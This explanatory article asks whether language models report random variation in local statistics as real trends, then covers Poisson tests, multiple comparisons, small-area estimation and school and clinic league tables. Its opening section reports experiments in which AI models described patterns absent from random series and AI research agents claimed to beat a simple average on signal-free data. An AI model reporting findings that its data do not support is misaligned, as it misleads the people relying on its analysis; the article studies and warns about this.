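# Do Language Models Report Random Variation in Local Statistics as Real Trends?

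## What random variation in local figures looks like

Governments, police forces and schools publish yearly figures for small places, such as burglaries in a town, deaths in a county or exam passes at one school. Some of the differences between years or places are random variation, or noise, which would arise even if the underlying rates were identical. People have often mistaken this noise for success or failure, for example in league tables of schools and clinics. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write reports from the same figures and may make the same mistake.

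Language models probably often report random variation in local statistics as real trends, though the wording of the prompt makes a difference. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models explained the regularity in 724 number series, some of them random. The models tended to describe patterns that the numbers did not contain, and most did better once the prompt allowed "random" as an answer. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), four AI agents each received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight candidate predictors. When the data held no signal, all four reported that they could beat a simple average, and they did so more often than a conventional statistical test gave a false positive. Neither experiment used figures for towns or schools, so the conclusion about local statistics is partly an inference.

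### One town, two years

Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 12 burglaries one year and 18 the next. The burglary rate rises 50%, from 1.2 to 1.8 per 1,000 people. Residents mostly care about the underlying rate, which is the town's long-run risk of burglary. They cannot observe it, but each year's figure estimates it with some error. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

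For fairly rare events that happen independently of one another, statisticians usually start from the Poisson distribution. If a town expects λ burglaries a year, the chance of exactly x is λ^x e^(−λ) / x!, and the variance equals the mean. The standard error of a count D is therefore about √D. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, gives this formula for deaths in the United States. The standard error is 3.5 for 12 burglaries, or 29% of the count, and 35 for 1,200 burglaries, or under 3%. This alone makes figures for small places proportionally more variable. Up to its 2022 data, the US National Center for Health Statistics printed an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, a threshold that a count of 12 would not have met.

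To judge the rise, divide it by its own standard error. The variances of the two counts add, so

z = (18 − 12) / √(12 + 18) = 6 / √30 ≈ 1.1.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 95% level when z reaches 1.96. If the underlying rate was the same in both years, each of the 30 burglaries was as likely to fall in one year as in the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 18 or more heads in 30 tosses is 0.18. Doubling this to allow for a fall as well as a rise gives an exact p-value of about 0.36, compared with 0.27 from the normal approximation. Both values mean that a gap this wide is common between two years with the same risk. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) describes the exact method, which dates from 1940, and shows that it is conservative, meaning that its false alarm rate is below its stated level.

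The underlying burglary rate may still have changed, since two small counts carry very little information in either direction. The same coin-toss argument gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two underlying rates that runs from a fall of about 30% to more than a tripling. Wheeler (2018), in *Testing changes in short run crime patterns*, simulated 100,000 pairs of counts for each of several true increases. When the expected count was 5 crimes, every test he tried had low power to detect even a doubling of the rate. A report that restates "no significant change" as "burglary is stable" therefore makes a new error, because it treats weak evidence of a change as evidence that there was none.

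Wheeler, a crime analyst, urges his colleagues to stop using percent change. He had proposed replacing it in spreadsheets with 2(√current − √previous), but in his own simulations an alarm threshold of 3 gave about 4 false alarms in 100, when he had expected about one in 1,000. The formula allows for chance in this year's count but treats last year's count as exact, although that count is just as noisy. For the town, the formula gives 1.56. Dividing by √2 to allow for noise in both years reduces this to 1.1.

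Even 1.1 may overstate the evidence for a real change. Burglaries are not fully independent, since one burglar can break into several homes on a street in a week, and Wheeler notes that crime counts often vary more than the Poisson distribution implies. When they do, √D understates the random variation.

### But the police counted every burglary

A police chief could object that the force counted every recorded burglary, not a sample, so the figures have no sampling error and 18 is more than 12.

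The objection is correct about the count itself. Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, gives the best example, a presidential election in which everybody votes. A confidence interval around the winner's share would serve no purpose, because the votes cast decide the result and nobody wants to generalise beyond them. He contrasts this with a registry of every case of some cancer in a country. That count is also complete, but anyone who uses it to plan for future patients is treating it as evidence about people who are not in it. Alexander argues that p-values and confidence intervals make sense only when there is a wider target population like this, and that researchers should name it. Two of the 13 whole-population studies he reviewed did so.

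People nearly always use local figures on crime and health as a guide to the next year. *Why Confidence Intervals Should be Used in Reporting Studies of Complete Populations* (Redelings, Sorvillo and colleagues, 2012) points out that sending help to areas with high disease rates is justified only if the excess would continue there, so it matters how much of the excess is due to chance. Official statisticians also allow for chance in their own complete counts. Kochanek and colleagues treat a year's deaths as one of many results that could have arisen under the same circumstances. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) does the same in *Homicide in England and Wales: year ending March 2025*, published in February 2026. Separate homicide incidents fell from 549 to 508, and ONS used a z-test to check whether the underlying risk had changed. The formula used for the burglaries gives 41/√1,057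 ≈ 1.3, and ONS reports that the fall was not statistically significant.

The figure of 18 is only an estimate of how risky the town has become, although it is an exact count of the burglaries and an insurer paying the claims needs no standard error.

### Three hundred towns

Suppose 300 towns have the same underlying burglary rate, and it stays at 12 a year for two years. Some towns will still record a rise of 50% or more by chance.

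If X and Y are the first-year and second-year counts, a rise of at least half means that Y − 1.5X is zero or more. That quantity has a mean of 12 − 18 = −6 and a variance of 12 + 2.25 × 12 = 39, so its standard deviation is 6.2 and zero lies 0.96 standard deviations above the mean. The normal curve gives a probability of 0.17 beyond that point, or about 50 towns. This approximation needs a check because counts are whole numbers and slightly skewed. The exact probability is the sum, over every possible first-year count x, of the Poisson probability of x times the probability that the second count is at least 1.5x. That sum is 0.179, or about 54 towns. By symmetry, roughly another 54 show a fall of a third or more. A reporter or a program that goes through the whole list will therefore find more than a hundred large changes, even though the underlying rates have not changed.

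Testing each town helps, but a test with a false-positive rate of 5% would still flag about 15 of the 300 by chance. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. The more areas, years or measures someone examines, the more chance findings turn up. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. This also makes real changes harder to detect, which is already difficult when counts are small.

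The 54 towns made the list because they had few burglaries in the first year, about 8 on average, and many in the second, about 15. Their underlying rate is still 12, so in the third year they will average about 12, a fall of a fifth. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones when the extreme results were partly due to chance. If a council bought cameras after the bad year, the cameras will seem to have reduced burglaries. One defence is shrinkage, which pulls a noisy figure toward an average before anyone ranks it or reacts to it.

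Homicide figures provide a real but less clear example. For the year to March 2024, ONS reported that victims in the East Midlands had risen from 34 to 58. Taken alone, that rise gives z = 2.5 (p = 0.012), but it was the largest among ten areas (nine English regions and Wales) and is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Victims are also not independent of each other, because one incident can kill several people, which is why ONS tests incidents. The only other areas with increases that year were the South West and Wales, and none of the three had an increase the following year. ONS then recorded rises of 16 victims in the East of England, to 56, and 13 in the South East, to 63. Neither rise reaches z = 1.96. This pattern is consistent with random variation, though two years of figures cannot rule out real local changes. The College of Policing, the professional body for police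 in England and Wales, analysed homicides from 2019/20 to 2021/22 and found that monthly counts in most forces followed patterns indicative of random variation.

Random variation causes smaller percentage changes in larger counts, but these changes can still be bigger than one might expect. Wheeler (2015), in *New paper*, estimated by simulation that a rise from about 100 crimes would have to exceed 40% for false alarms to stay at 1 in 100.

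### Comparing two survey estimates

Many local figures come from samples and so have sampling error. In the United States, a county's poverty rate usually comes from the American Community Survey, which questions only some households. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using American Community Survey Data* (2019) explains the margin of error published with each estimate. A margin of error is a multiple of the standard error and gives the half-width of a confidence interval, so readers need to know the confidence level to interpret it. The Bureau uses 90%, which makes the margin 1.645 standard errors, compared with 1.96 at 95%.

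To compare estimates A and B, divide each margin by 1.645 to recover the standard errors, then compute

z = |A − B| / √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

The difference is significant at the 90% level if z exceeds 1.645. The burglary test uses the same formula, with each count serving as its own squared standard error. The handbook's example is the percentage of householders aged 65 or older who live alone. Indiana's estimate is 10.8%, with a margin of 0.2 points, and Arizona's is 10.5%, with a margin of 0.3. This gives a z of 1.37, so the data do not establish that the two states differ. Florida, at 12.6%, differs from Arizona with a z of 9.6. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* offers a shortcut, which is to use the margins in place of the standard errors and check whether the result exceeds 1.

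Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap can't replace the significance test, because estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. For example, estimates of 10 and 11.5, each with a margin of error of 1, have overlapping intervals, but their difference of 1.5 exceeds its own margin of error, which is √2, or about 1.41. The test also needs adjusting when estimates share data. The Bureau publishes figures for its smallest areas only as multi-year averages, and two successive five-year releases have four years of data in common. The standard error of their difference must be multiplied by √(1 − C), where C is the shared fraction. Even with this correction, the Bureau warns against reading the result as change between the last two years. Its free testing spreadsheet doesn't correct for multiple comparisons, so running it at the 90% level on 100 separate pairs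 of counties with identical true values would produce about ten false differences on average.

### Four kinds of sentence

Writers can put the same two burglary counts into sentences that need very different amounts of support.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare arithmetic | Burglaries rose from 12 to 18. | Two correct counts |
| Trend | Burglary is rising in the town. | Evidence that the underlying rate went up |
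| Rank or difference | The town has a worse burglary problem than its neighbours. | A test of the difference, with allowance for the number of places compared |
| Cause | Burglaries rose because the council dimmed the street lights. | Evidence of a real rise, and grounds for thinking it would not have happened otherwise |

The calculated change is correct whatever the underlying rate did, but people seldom read it as just a calculation. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, in *A new definition*, is concerned about accurate statements that communicate something "the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support". Its example is an interest rate that drops from March to April but remains higher than at the start of the year. It would be correct to write that rates "reduced from March to April", but writing that they "are falling", based on one month's data, could mislead.

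The statement "burglaries rose from 12 to 18" is safe in a table. It becomes misleading when the context leads readers to think the town's underlying risk has changed and the figures cannot support that conclusion. Changing the tense, as in "burglaries are rising", is enough to mislead, and so is using a verb such as "surged". "Up 50%" misleads by leaving out the small numbers that would have made a careful reader cautious. A writer can also mislead with accurate statements by picking the town out of 300 because its rise was the largest. "Burglaries rose after the council dimmed the lights" literally states only the order of events, but most readers will think the dimming caused the rise.

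U.S. Census Bureau guidance asks for a significance test before any statement that "directly or indirectly" implies a comparison. The Bureau's *Do I need to consider the margins of error (MOE)* states that every statement in its reports and press releases undergoes one. *Understanding and Using American Community Survey Data* (2020), in its version for journalists, adds that even large differences may not be significant for small segments of the sample.

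Few publishers are that strict, and even good statistical offices can make this mistake easy. The main points at the top of the ONS homicide article include an 8% fall in victims, to the lowest number since 2015. The finding that the fall in incidents was not statistically significant appears only in the body, so a summary based on the main points alone would have the right figures but omit that finding.

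## How small-area estimation separates local differences from noise

In small places, a significance test often finds no clear difference between two local figures, and that result gives no best guess at the underlying rate. Small-area estimation provides one by improving an area's figure with information from other areas, other years or related data. It also quantifies how much of a local difference to believe. Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, call an area small when its sample is too small to give a reliable figure, so even a state can be a small area in a national survey.

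### The Fay–Herriot model

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the best-known small-area estimation model in 1979. They needed income estimates for American places with fewer than 1,000 residents, where the sample was often tiny.

The model assumes that an area's direct estimate, computed only from its own data, equals the underlying rate plus a sampling error with known variance ψ. It also assumes that the underlying rate equals a regression prediction plus a local departure with variance σ². The regression is fitted to all the areas at once, using information available for every area, such as tax records. A large ψ means that the survey estimate is noisy, while a large σ² means that underlying rates tend to differ substantially from the regression's predictions.

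The model then combines the two figures:

combined estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ² / (σ² + ψ).

If the direct estimate has weight w, the expected squared error is w²ψ + (1 − w)²σ², because the sampling error and the local departure are independent. This error is smallest when w = γ, where it equals γψ. The direct estimate alone has an expected squared error of ψ, which is always larger.

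Suppose a survey puts a district's poverty rate at 30%, with a standard error of 8 points. The regression predicts 20%, and the standard deviation of districts around their predictions is 4 points. Then ψ = 64, σ² = 16 and

γ = 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.2

combined estimate = 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22%

standard error = √(0.2 × 64) ≈ 3.6 points.

The best guess is that a fifth of the ten-point gap is real. The error falls from 8 points to 3.6, but the district's own survey adds little to that gain, because the prediction alone would have had an error of 4. With a sample sixteen times as large, the standard error would be 2 points and γ would be 0.8. The combined estimate would then be 28%, which would keep eight points of the gap.

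These figures ignore error in the fitted model. Statisticians have to estimate σ² and the regression from the same areas, and Rao and Rao note that the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of areas, so it can be large when there are few. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, estimated the median income of four-person families in 15 southeastern US states in 1979. Their figures imply that treating the fitted model as exact would put the remaining error variance at about 7% of the direct estimates' variance. When they allowed for error in the fit, it was between 38% and 79%, depending on the state.

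### James–Stein and empirical Bayes

The idea is older than Fay and Herriot's paper. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that anyone estimating three or more averages at once, from data with normal errors, can achieve a lower total squared error than by using each sample average on its own. This holds whatever the true averages are. Willard James and Stein published an explicit formula in 1961. For m areas with the same sampling variance V, a version that shrinks toward the overall average is

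estimate = average + (1 − B) × (direct estimate − average), where B = V(m − 3) / S

and S is the sum of the squared deviations from the average. If the areas differ only by chance, S will be close to (m − 1)V and B will be close to 1, so every estimate moves almost all the way to the average. Real differences make S larger and B smaller. The spread of the figures therefore determines how far to shrink them.

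The 300 towns with identical burglary rates are a good test of the formula, although counts meet its assumptions only roughly. Each town expects 12 burglaries, so V is 12 and S will be about 299 × 12. B is then about 0.99, and a town that recorded 18 burglaries gets an estimate of about 12.0. Chance variation in S could easily reduce B to 0.92, which would make the estimate 12.5. Both estimates remove almost all of the apparent 50% rise, which is correct because the town's risk never changed.

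In the 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris interpreted the formula in terms of empirical Bayes. A Bayesian statistician starts, before looking at the data, with a prior distribution that describes how the underlying rates are likely to vary. Empirical Bayes estimates that distribution from the areas themselves, and 1 − B then has the same role as γ. Fay and Herriot extended the approach to areas with unequal sampling variances and replaced the overall average with a regression prediction. The Census Bureau adopted Fay and Herriot's method for its income estimates, as Datta and Ghosh recount.

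Stein's guarantee covers only the total error over all areas. It doesn't promise a better estimate for any particular town.

### County poverty in the United States

The Census Bureau now uses this kind of model for its Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates (SAIPE), which give every county a poverty rate each year. Its *Use of ACS Data to Produce SAIPE Model-Based Estimates of Poverty* identifies Fay–Herriot models as the basis of the state and county figures. Errors in these estimates can affect how much federal money school districts receive for children from low-income families.

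The U.S. Census Bureau's *2010 - 2024 County-Level Estimation Details* describes how the Bureau estimates poverty in each county. The direct estimate is the county's count of people in poverty from a single year of the American Community Survey. The regression predicts that count from five other counts: tax exemptions on returns with incomes below the poverty line, all tax exemptions, recipients of food assistance, residents, and people in poverty at the 2000 census. The regression uses logarithms so that the largest counties don't dominate. The Bureau weights the direct estimate and the prediction by their precision, as in the worked example, and uses the prediction alone for a county with no poor children in its sample. It then scales the counties to add up to their state's total and publishes a 90% confidence interval for each. The Bureau found that error in the weights was negligible,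 which is plausible with about 3,100 counties to fit but would not have been with Datta and Ghosh's 15 states.

School districts are harder to estimate because many are far smaller than a county. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quantifying Relative Error in the School District Estimates* gives the typical error in the estimated number of school-age children in poverty. The Bureau calls these 2009 values an approximate upper bound for 2010, when it improved the method. The last column shows the values multiplied by 1.645.

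| District population | Median relative error | Approximate 90% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | 67% | ±110% |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | 42% | ±69% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 35% | ±58% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 28% | ±46% |
| 20,000 to 65,000 | 23% | ±38% |
| 65,000 and up | 15% | ±25% |

If a district in the smallest group has an estimated 30 poor children, the interval around that estimate runs from zero to about 63. Modelling has reduced the error, but it is still too large to support most statements about a single small district.

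The county figures are much better, but few show a statistically significant change from one year to the next. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates* (2026) reports statistically significant decreases in poverty rates in 4.5% of counties between 2023 and 2024, and increases in 1.9%. The other counties, about 94%, had no statistically significant change. For *Percent Change in the Poverty Rate* (2023), a map of county changes between 2021 and 2022, the Bureau tested changes at the 90% confidence level and did not calculate them for counties whose boundaries had shifted substantially.

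If no county's rate had changed, tests with an exact 10% false-positive rate would flag about 314 of the 3,143 counties. The Bureau flagged about 200, but shrunken estimates usually produce fewer false alarms than the stated rate because they vary less by chance than their published errors suggest. In the worked example, sampling error moves the combined estimate by only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points, compared with a standard error of 3.6. The 200 flagged changes are therefore unlikely to be all noise, though some probably are.

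The U.S. Census Bureau's *Guidance for Making Year-to-Year Comparisons of SAIPE Estimates* offers an approximate test for other pairs of years. If the difference is smaller than its margin of error, the Bureau calls the comparison "inconclusive". The guidance's example compares two different counties, with estimates of 15.1% and 18.2%. In *General Cautions About Comparing Estimates*, however, the Bureau declines to give general guidance for comparing arbitrary pairs of counties. Errors in the county estimates are correlated because all counties share the same regression coefficients and the Bureau scales the estimates to common totals. The correlations average less than 5% but can exceed 30%. The Bureau has no method for comparing school district estimates across years.

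### What shrinkage can hide

Shrinkage reduces the average error but makes errors larger in unusual places. Suppose the district's underlying poverty rate is 36% because a factory closed after the date of the tax records. The combined estimate would average 0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 20 = 23.2%, nearly 13 points too low, and its 90% interval would almost never include the true rate. The direct estimate would be right on average, with a standard error of 8 points.

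In this example, shrinkage lowers a district's expected squared error only if its underlying rate is within about 10 points of the prediction. Under the model, about one district in 70 falls outside that range. More will if extreme districts are more common than a normal distribution implies. Rao and Rao describe a version that lets the variance of the local departure differ between areas, which can weaken the shrinkage for areas that clearly don't fit the prediction.

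The result also depends on σ², which has to be estimated. The combined estimate falls to 20.6% if districts typically depart from their predictions by 2 points instead of 4, and rises to 25% if they depart by 8. With few areas, the estimate of σ² can be zero, which makes γ zero everywhere and gives the local surveys no weight. Datta and Ghosh warn that the usual error estimate performs poorly in that case.

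A poor regression causes a different problem. Standard fitting gives areas with noisy surveys the least influence on the regression, although their estimates rely most on its predictions. Rao and Rao review an alternative, the observed best predictor, that gives these areas more influence. It can be much more accurate than the standard method when the regression is wrong, and about as accurate when the regression is right and there are many areas.

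Even when the model is correct, the combined estimates vary less than the true rates. Suppose the model predicts 20% for each of 1,000 districts, with the same variances as before. About 23 districts will have an underlying rate above 28%. About 186 of the direct estimates will be above 28%, and almost certainly none of the combined estimates will be. Each combined estimate is the best guess for its own district, but counting the combined estimates above a threshold gives the wrong number of districts.

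### Maps and ranks

Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, showed that the same problem affects maps. They simulated kidney and ureter cancer rates for US counties, using real populations but drawing each county's underlying rate at random, independently of geography and population. Any pattern on the map therefore had to be an artefact. They then highlighted the top tenth of counties, first by raw rate and then by shrunken estimate.

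The average US county had 80,000 people. Counties highlighted for their raw rates averaged 16,000, and those highlighted for their shrunken estimates averaged 190,000. Mapping shrunken estimates instead of raw rates therefore shifts attention from small rural counties to cities.

Their formula shows why. The average rate was 4.65 deaths per 100,000 people, and the shrunken estimate for a county with y deaths and n people is (20 + y) / (430,000 + n), after rounding. In a county of 5,000, a single death gives a raw rate of 20 per 100,000, above the cutoff of 11.2 for the top tenth. The county's shrunken estimate is 4.8, below the cutoff of 5.0 for shrunken estimates. A county of one million with 60 deaths has a raw rate of 6.0, too low for the map of raw rates, but its shrunken estimate of 5.6 is high enough for the map of shrunken estimates.

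The same pattern appears in survey data. Gelman and Price also modelled household levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in 274 counties where officials had measured between 1 and 261 homes per county. Under their equations, a county with one measured home has a 20% chance of ranking in the top tenth by raw average and a 2% chance by shrunken estimate. For a county with 261 measured homes, the chances are 7% and 13%.

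Highlighting only statistically significant counties doesn't solve the problem, because in a very large county even a trivial excess is significant. Gelman and Price found a standardised score that removes the artefact for continuous data, but it doesn't estimate the rate, which is what readers want to know. They also suggested drawing several maps, each showing one set of underlying rates consistent with the data. A pattern that appears on most of the maps is probably real. They thought this would confuse most audiences, and concluded that they knew of "no satisfactory solution to the problem of generating maps for general use".

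Their argument applies when someone searches the estimates for extremes, whether by looking at a map or by writing a list of the ten worst counties. It doesn't undermine the estimate for a single county.

Rankings are unreliable for a related reason. Shrinkage leaves the order of areas unchanged if they all have the same prediction and the same γ, so the ranks are as noisy as before. If predictions or sample sizes differ, shrinkage can change the order, but the new order may be no more certain. In Datta and Ghosh's data, Alabama had the lowest direct estimate of median income, $17,978, and Mississippi was sixth lowest at $19,167. After one form of shrinkage, Mississippi was lowest at $18,371 and Alabama was fifth lowest at $19,047. The direct estimates differed by about half a standard error, so the survey alone could not establish which state had the lower median income.

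Published ranks seldom show this uncertainty, but the U.S. Census Bureau warns that places in the tables of highest and lowest values in its *Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates* may not differ statistically.

### Checking a sentence against the estimates

Small-area estimation gives each area an estimate and a standard error, so a checker can calculate how likely a written claim is to be true. The table shows these probabilities for the district with a combined estimate of 22%. The comparison assumes that a neighbouring district has an estimate of 24% and the same standard error, and that the two districts' errors are independent.

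| Claim | Chance that it is true under the model |
|---|---|
| Poverty is between 16% and 28%. | 90% |
| Poverty is higher than the predicted 20%. | 71% |
| The neighbour has more poverty. | 65% |
| Poverty is 30% or more. | 1% |

A report that gave the district's poverty rate as 30% would match the survey, but the underlying rate is very probably lower. The claim that poverty is above the prediction is more likely true than false, though far from established. Changing σ to 2 points lowers its probability to 62%, and changing σ to 8 points raises it to 81%. If the checker requires a probability of 90%, the claim fails under all three assumptions about σ, so the verdict doesn't depend on which one is used. Claims whose verdict does change with σ should count as inconclusive. In simulated data the underlying rates are known, so the checker can compare claims with them directly.

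News stories already make such claims. *Area Poverty Rates Show Improvement* (Burke, 2026), a story for the radio station WLZZ, reported that poverty rates across northeastern Indiana declined from 2023 to 2024. That may be true, but simultaneous declines in several neighbouring counties are weaker evidence than they seem. Indiana's own estimate also fell, and scaling county estimates to a lower state total can lower all of them at once. A checker would need the Bureau's significance results for those counties, or a test of the region's combined rate that allows for correlated errors, to support the claim.

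## What re-analyses of school, clinic and county league tables found

News outlets have long turned local figures into league tables, which rank schools, hospitals or places by an outcome. Since the 1990s, several statisticians have re-analysed published rankings to estimate how much of the order was due to chance.

An early example was *League tables and their limitations* (1996), by Harvey Goldstein, who studied school results, and David Spiegelhalter, a medical statistician. A school that admits high achievers will get good exam results whatever its teaching is like, and a hospital with sicker patients will have more deaths. Goldstein (2014) recounts in *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* that the 1996 paper showed how a statistical model can allow for such differences, and how to put an interval around a rank as well as a rate. Adjusting for intake makes a comparison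 fairer but doesn't remove random variation, so the interval is still needed.

### Fifty-two fertility clinics

The UK's fertility regulator publishes each clinic's live birth rate per cycle of treatment, adjusted for patients' ages and other factors. *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998) re-analysed the results of 52 clinics for treatment that began between April 1994 and March 1995. The adjusted rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%, and the national rate was 14.5%.

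The paper estimates the uncertainty in the ranks by simulation. Each clinic's rate and confidence interval define a normal distribution of plausible underlying rates. A computer draws one rate at random from each clinic's distribution, ranks the clinics by these rates, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of a clinic's simulated ranks is the interval for its true rank. The paper illustrates the method with three invented clinics, whose rates are 4% (interval 3% to 5%), 5% (3% to 7%) and 6% (3% to 10%). The 6% clinic ranks first in 70% of the simulations, the 5% clinic in 21% and the 4% clinic in 9%, so a table that put the 6% clinic first would have about a 30% chance of being wrong.

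The intervals for the real clinics' ranks were very wide. Bourne Hall ranked 25th from the bottom with a rate of 14.1%, and its interval ran from 15th to 36th even though it had carried out 1,315 cycles, because many clinics in the middle of the table had similar rates. By the usual formula, Bourne Hall's rate was uncertain by about 1.9 points either way, and 17 other clinics had rates inside that range. Newham General, with 68 cycles, could have ranked anywhere from third from the bottom to third from the top.

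How confidently a clinic could be ranked depended more on its number of cycles than on its position in the table. King's College Hospital, with a rate of 8.6% on 1,453 cycles, was the only clinic that could be confidently placed in the bottom quarter. Withington Hospital had the lowest rate but could not be, because it had only 147 cycles. Southmead General was sixth from the top with 21.5% on 82 cycles, but could not be confidently placed even in the top half. First shrinking the rates toward a common average made little difference, because most clinics had enough cases.

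Marshall and Spiegelhalter also found large real differences. The intervals of 18 clinics excluded the national average, ten above it and eight below, when chance alone would produce two or three. All 18 could be placed confidently in the top or bottom half of the table. Ranks in successive years had a correlation of 0.65, which pure noise would not produce. Some of the gap between clinics may have come from differences in their patients, since the fertility specialist Robert Winston had criticised the adjustment as insufficient. A patient could still learn something by comparing the top of the table with the bottom, but almost nothing by comparing 20th place with 30th.

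Changes between years were harder to interpret. Of the 47 clinics that appeared in two successive reports, three had a significant fall in their birth rate and two a significant rise. Testing at the 5% level would produce two or three such results even if no clinic had changed, so some of the five may be false alarms. The rise at NURTURE, in Nottingham, is almost certainly real, because it gained 13.6 points and climbed 36 places to the top of the table, too large a change to be plausibly explained by chance. Changes in rank were a poor guide to real changes in the birth rate. All but two of the clinics that moved by up to 23 places had no significant change in their rate, including Sheffield Fertility Centre, which dropped 22 places after a fall of 4.2 points.

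The medical journal *BMJ* made this mistake when it identified BUPA Hospital in Norwich as the worst performer of 1993–94, with no live births from 22 treatments. If the hospital's underlying success rate had been 14.5%, it would have had about a 3% chance of no births, so one or two out of fifty clinics of that size would be expected to have such a year.

### School tables without their intervals

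England's education department used to publish a "contextual value added" score for every state secondary school. The score measured pupils' progress up to their GCSE exams at 16, allowing for earlier achievement and family background. The national average was set at 1,000, and six extra points meant roughly one grade higher per pupil in one exam. The department printed a 95% confidence interval beside each score.

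In *Understanding Uncertainty in School League Tables*, Leckie and Goldstein (2011) describe how the media dropped the intervals from these tables and sorted the schools by score before printing them. They give the BBC and *The Guardian* as examples and say that the media "invariably" discard the intervals, but do not count the outlets. They could not tell whether journalists misunderstood the intervals or wanted to simplify the tables for readers.

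In the 2010 scores for Bristol's 19 schools, two schools tied on 1,009.6, but the sorted table put one 6th and the other 7th. The schools from 8th to 16th place were within 6.4 points of each other, about one grade in one exam, while each score was uncertain by roughly 10 points or more either way. The simulation used for the clinics gave the 10th-placed school a rank interval of 4th to 16th.

Sixteen of the 19 schools scored above 1,000, but only four were significantly above it and three were significantly below. Weighted by pupils, though, Bristol's average was about 4 points above the national average, with a standard error of about 1.3. A claim that pupils in Bristol made slightly more progress than average would therefore have had better support than a claim about most of the individual schools.

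Leckie and Goldstein proposed reporting probabilities instead of ranks. For the three schools nearest their office, the chances of being the best of the three were 69%, 26% and 5%. The official intervals were suitable only for comparing one school with the national average, so they could not be used to work out these chances.

### Predicting a school seven years ahead

Parents who read the 2010 table were choosing schools for children who would take their exams in 2017. In *The limitations of using school league tables to inform school choice*, Leckie and Goldstein (2009) predicted schools' future performance from their current results and found that only "a handful" of schools could be distinguished from the average or from one another.

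The arithmetic is short. In the later paper, the correlation between a school's scores seven year groups apart is taken to be 0.64. The best prediction therefore keeps 64% of a school's distance from the average:

predicted score = 1,000 + 0.64 × (published score − 1,000).

The underlying scores of schools have a variance of 415, and pupils within a school vary around its level with a variance of 4,426. For a year group of n pupils, the share of the variation in school averages that is real is r = 415n / (415n + 4,426). The 95% margin around the prediction is

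1.96 × √(415 × (1 − 0.64² × r)).

Bristol's top school had 174 pupils and a score of 1,036.2, which gives an r of 0.94 and a prediction of 1,023. The margin is 31 points, compared with under 10 in the published table. The interval therefore runs from 992 to 1,054 and includes the national average of 1,000, so even this school could not be distinguished from average for the children whose parents were choosing. To be distinguishable, a school of that size would have needed a published score about 49 points above or below 1,000. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about one such school in 75 is that far from the average. In the 2010 table, by contrast, 56% of schools nationally differed significantly from the average.

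Most of the extra uncertainty comes from real change in schools over seven years, so larger year groups would hardly reduce it. A news report can therefore be right about how a school did last year and still mislead a parent who uses it to choose a school.

### Small counties and small schools

Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, collects cases in which people overlooked the rule that the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The best known is his map of kidney cancer in US counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest both tend to be rural, with small populations, and are mostly in the Midwest, South and West, often next to each other. Rates in small counties ranged from zero to about 20 per 100,000, while rates in the largest counties were all close to 5. Clean air and fresh food could seem to explain the low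 rates as convincingly as poverty and poor medical care could explain the high ones, but Gelman and Price had produced the same pattern in simulated data in which geography had no effect.

Small schools show the same pattern. Wainer and Harris Zwerling examined fifth-grade reading scores at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. If size made no difference, one or two of the 50 smallest schools would be among the 50 best, but six were. Nine of the 50 smallest were also among the 50 worst, and average fifth-grade scores hardly varied with size, so looking only at the top of the table would wrongly suggest that small schools teach better. In eleventh grade, students at larger schools did better on average.

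Chance may not explain all of this, because small schools could also truly differ more from one another. Economists have separated the two explanations for North Carolina, using several years of scores. *Improving School Accountability Measures* attributes 28% of the variance in fifth-grade reading scores to sampling variation at a school of average size, so most of the difference between schools in a single year was not sampling noise. Changes from year to year are less reliable, because subtracting one year's score from the next removes most of the lasting difference between schools and keeps the noise from both years. Education Next's *Randomly Accountable* calls single-year changes "very unreliable indicators" of where a school is heading.

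North Carolina paid awards to the schools that raised their scores the most over a year. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by Gelman (2005), noted that the smallest tenth of schools won the state's highest honours 27% of the time and the largest tenth about 1% of the time. The worst schools also came from the smallest tenth. Thomas Kane, one of the economists who analysed the scores, told Education Week (2001) that such systems were "picking out lucky and unlucky schools".

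Kane and Douglas Staiger expected newspapers to make the problem worse. In a paper for the Brookings Institution (Kane and Staiger, 2002), they pointed out that the average score of any group of 26 students in Massachusetts is likely to swing dramatically from year to year. If one year's score is the measure of success, they wrote, the *Boston Globe* and similar newspapers will eventually praise "virtually every variant of educational practice". Some school using each method will have a lucky year, and a reporter who visits it will credit the method.

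Wainer connects the same mistake to a very expensive policy of supporting smaller high schools across the United States, which the Gates Foundation began in the late 1990s and several others joined. Near Seattle, Mountlake Terrace High School used a grant of almost a million dollars to split its 1,800 students among five small schools, and students complained that teachers "ended up teaching things they don't really know". The foundation moved away from this approach in 2005. In his annual letter, Gates (2009) wrote that many of the small schools "did not improve students' achievement in any significant way".

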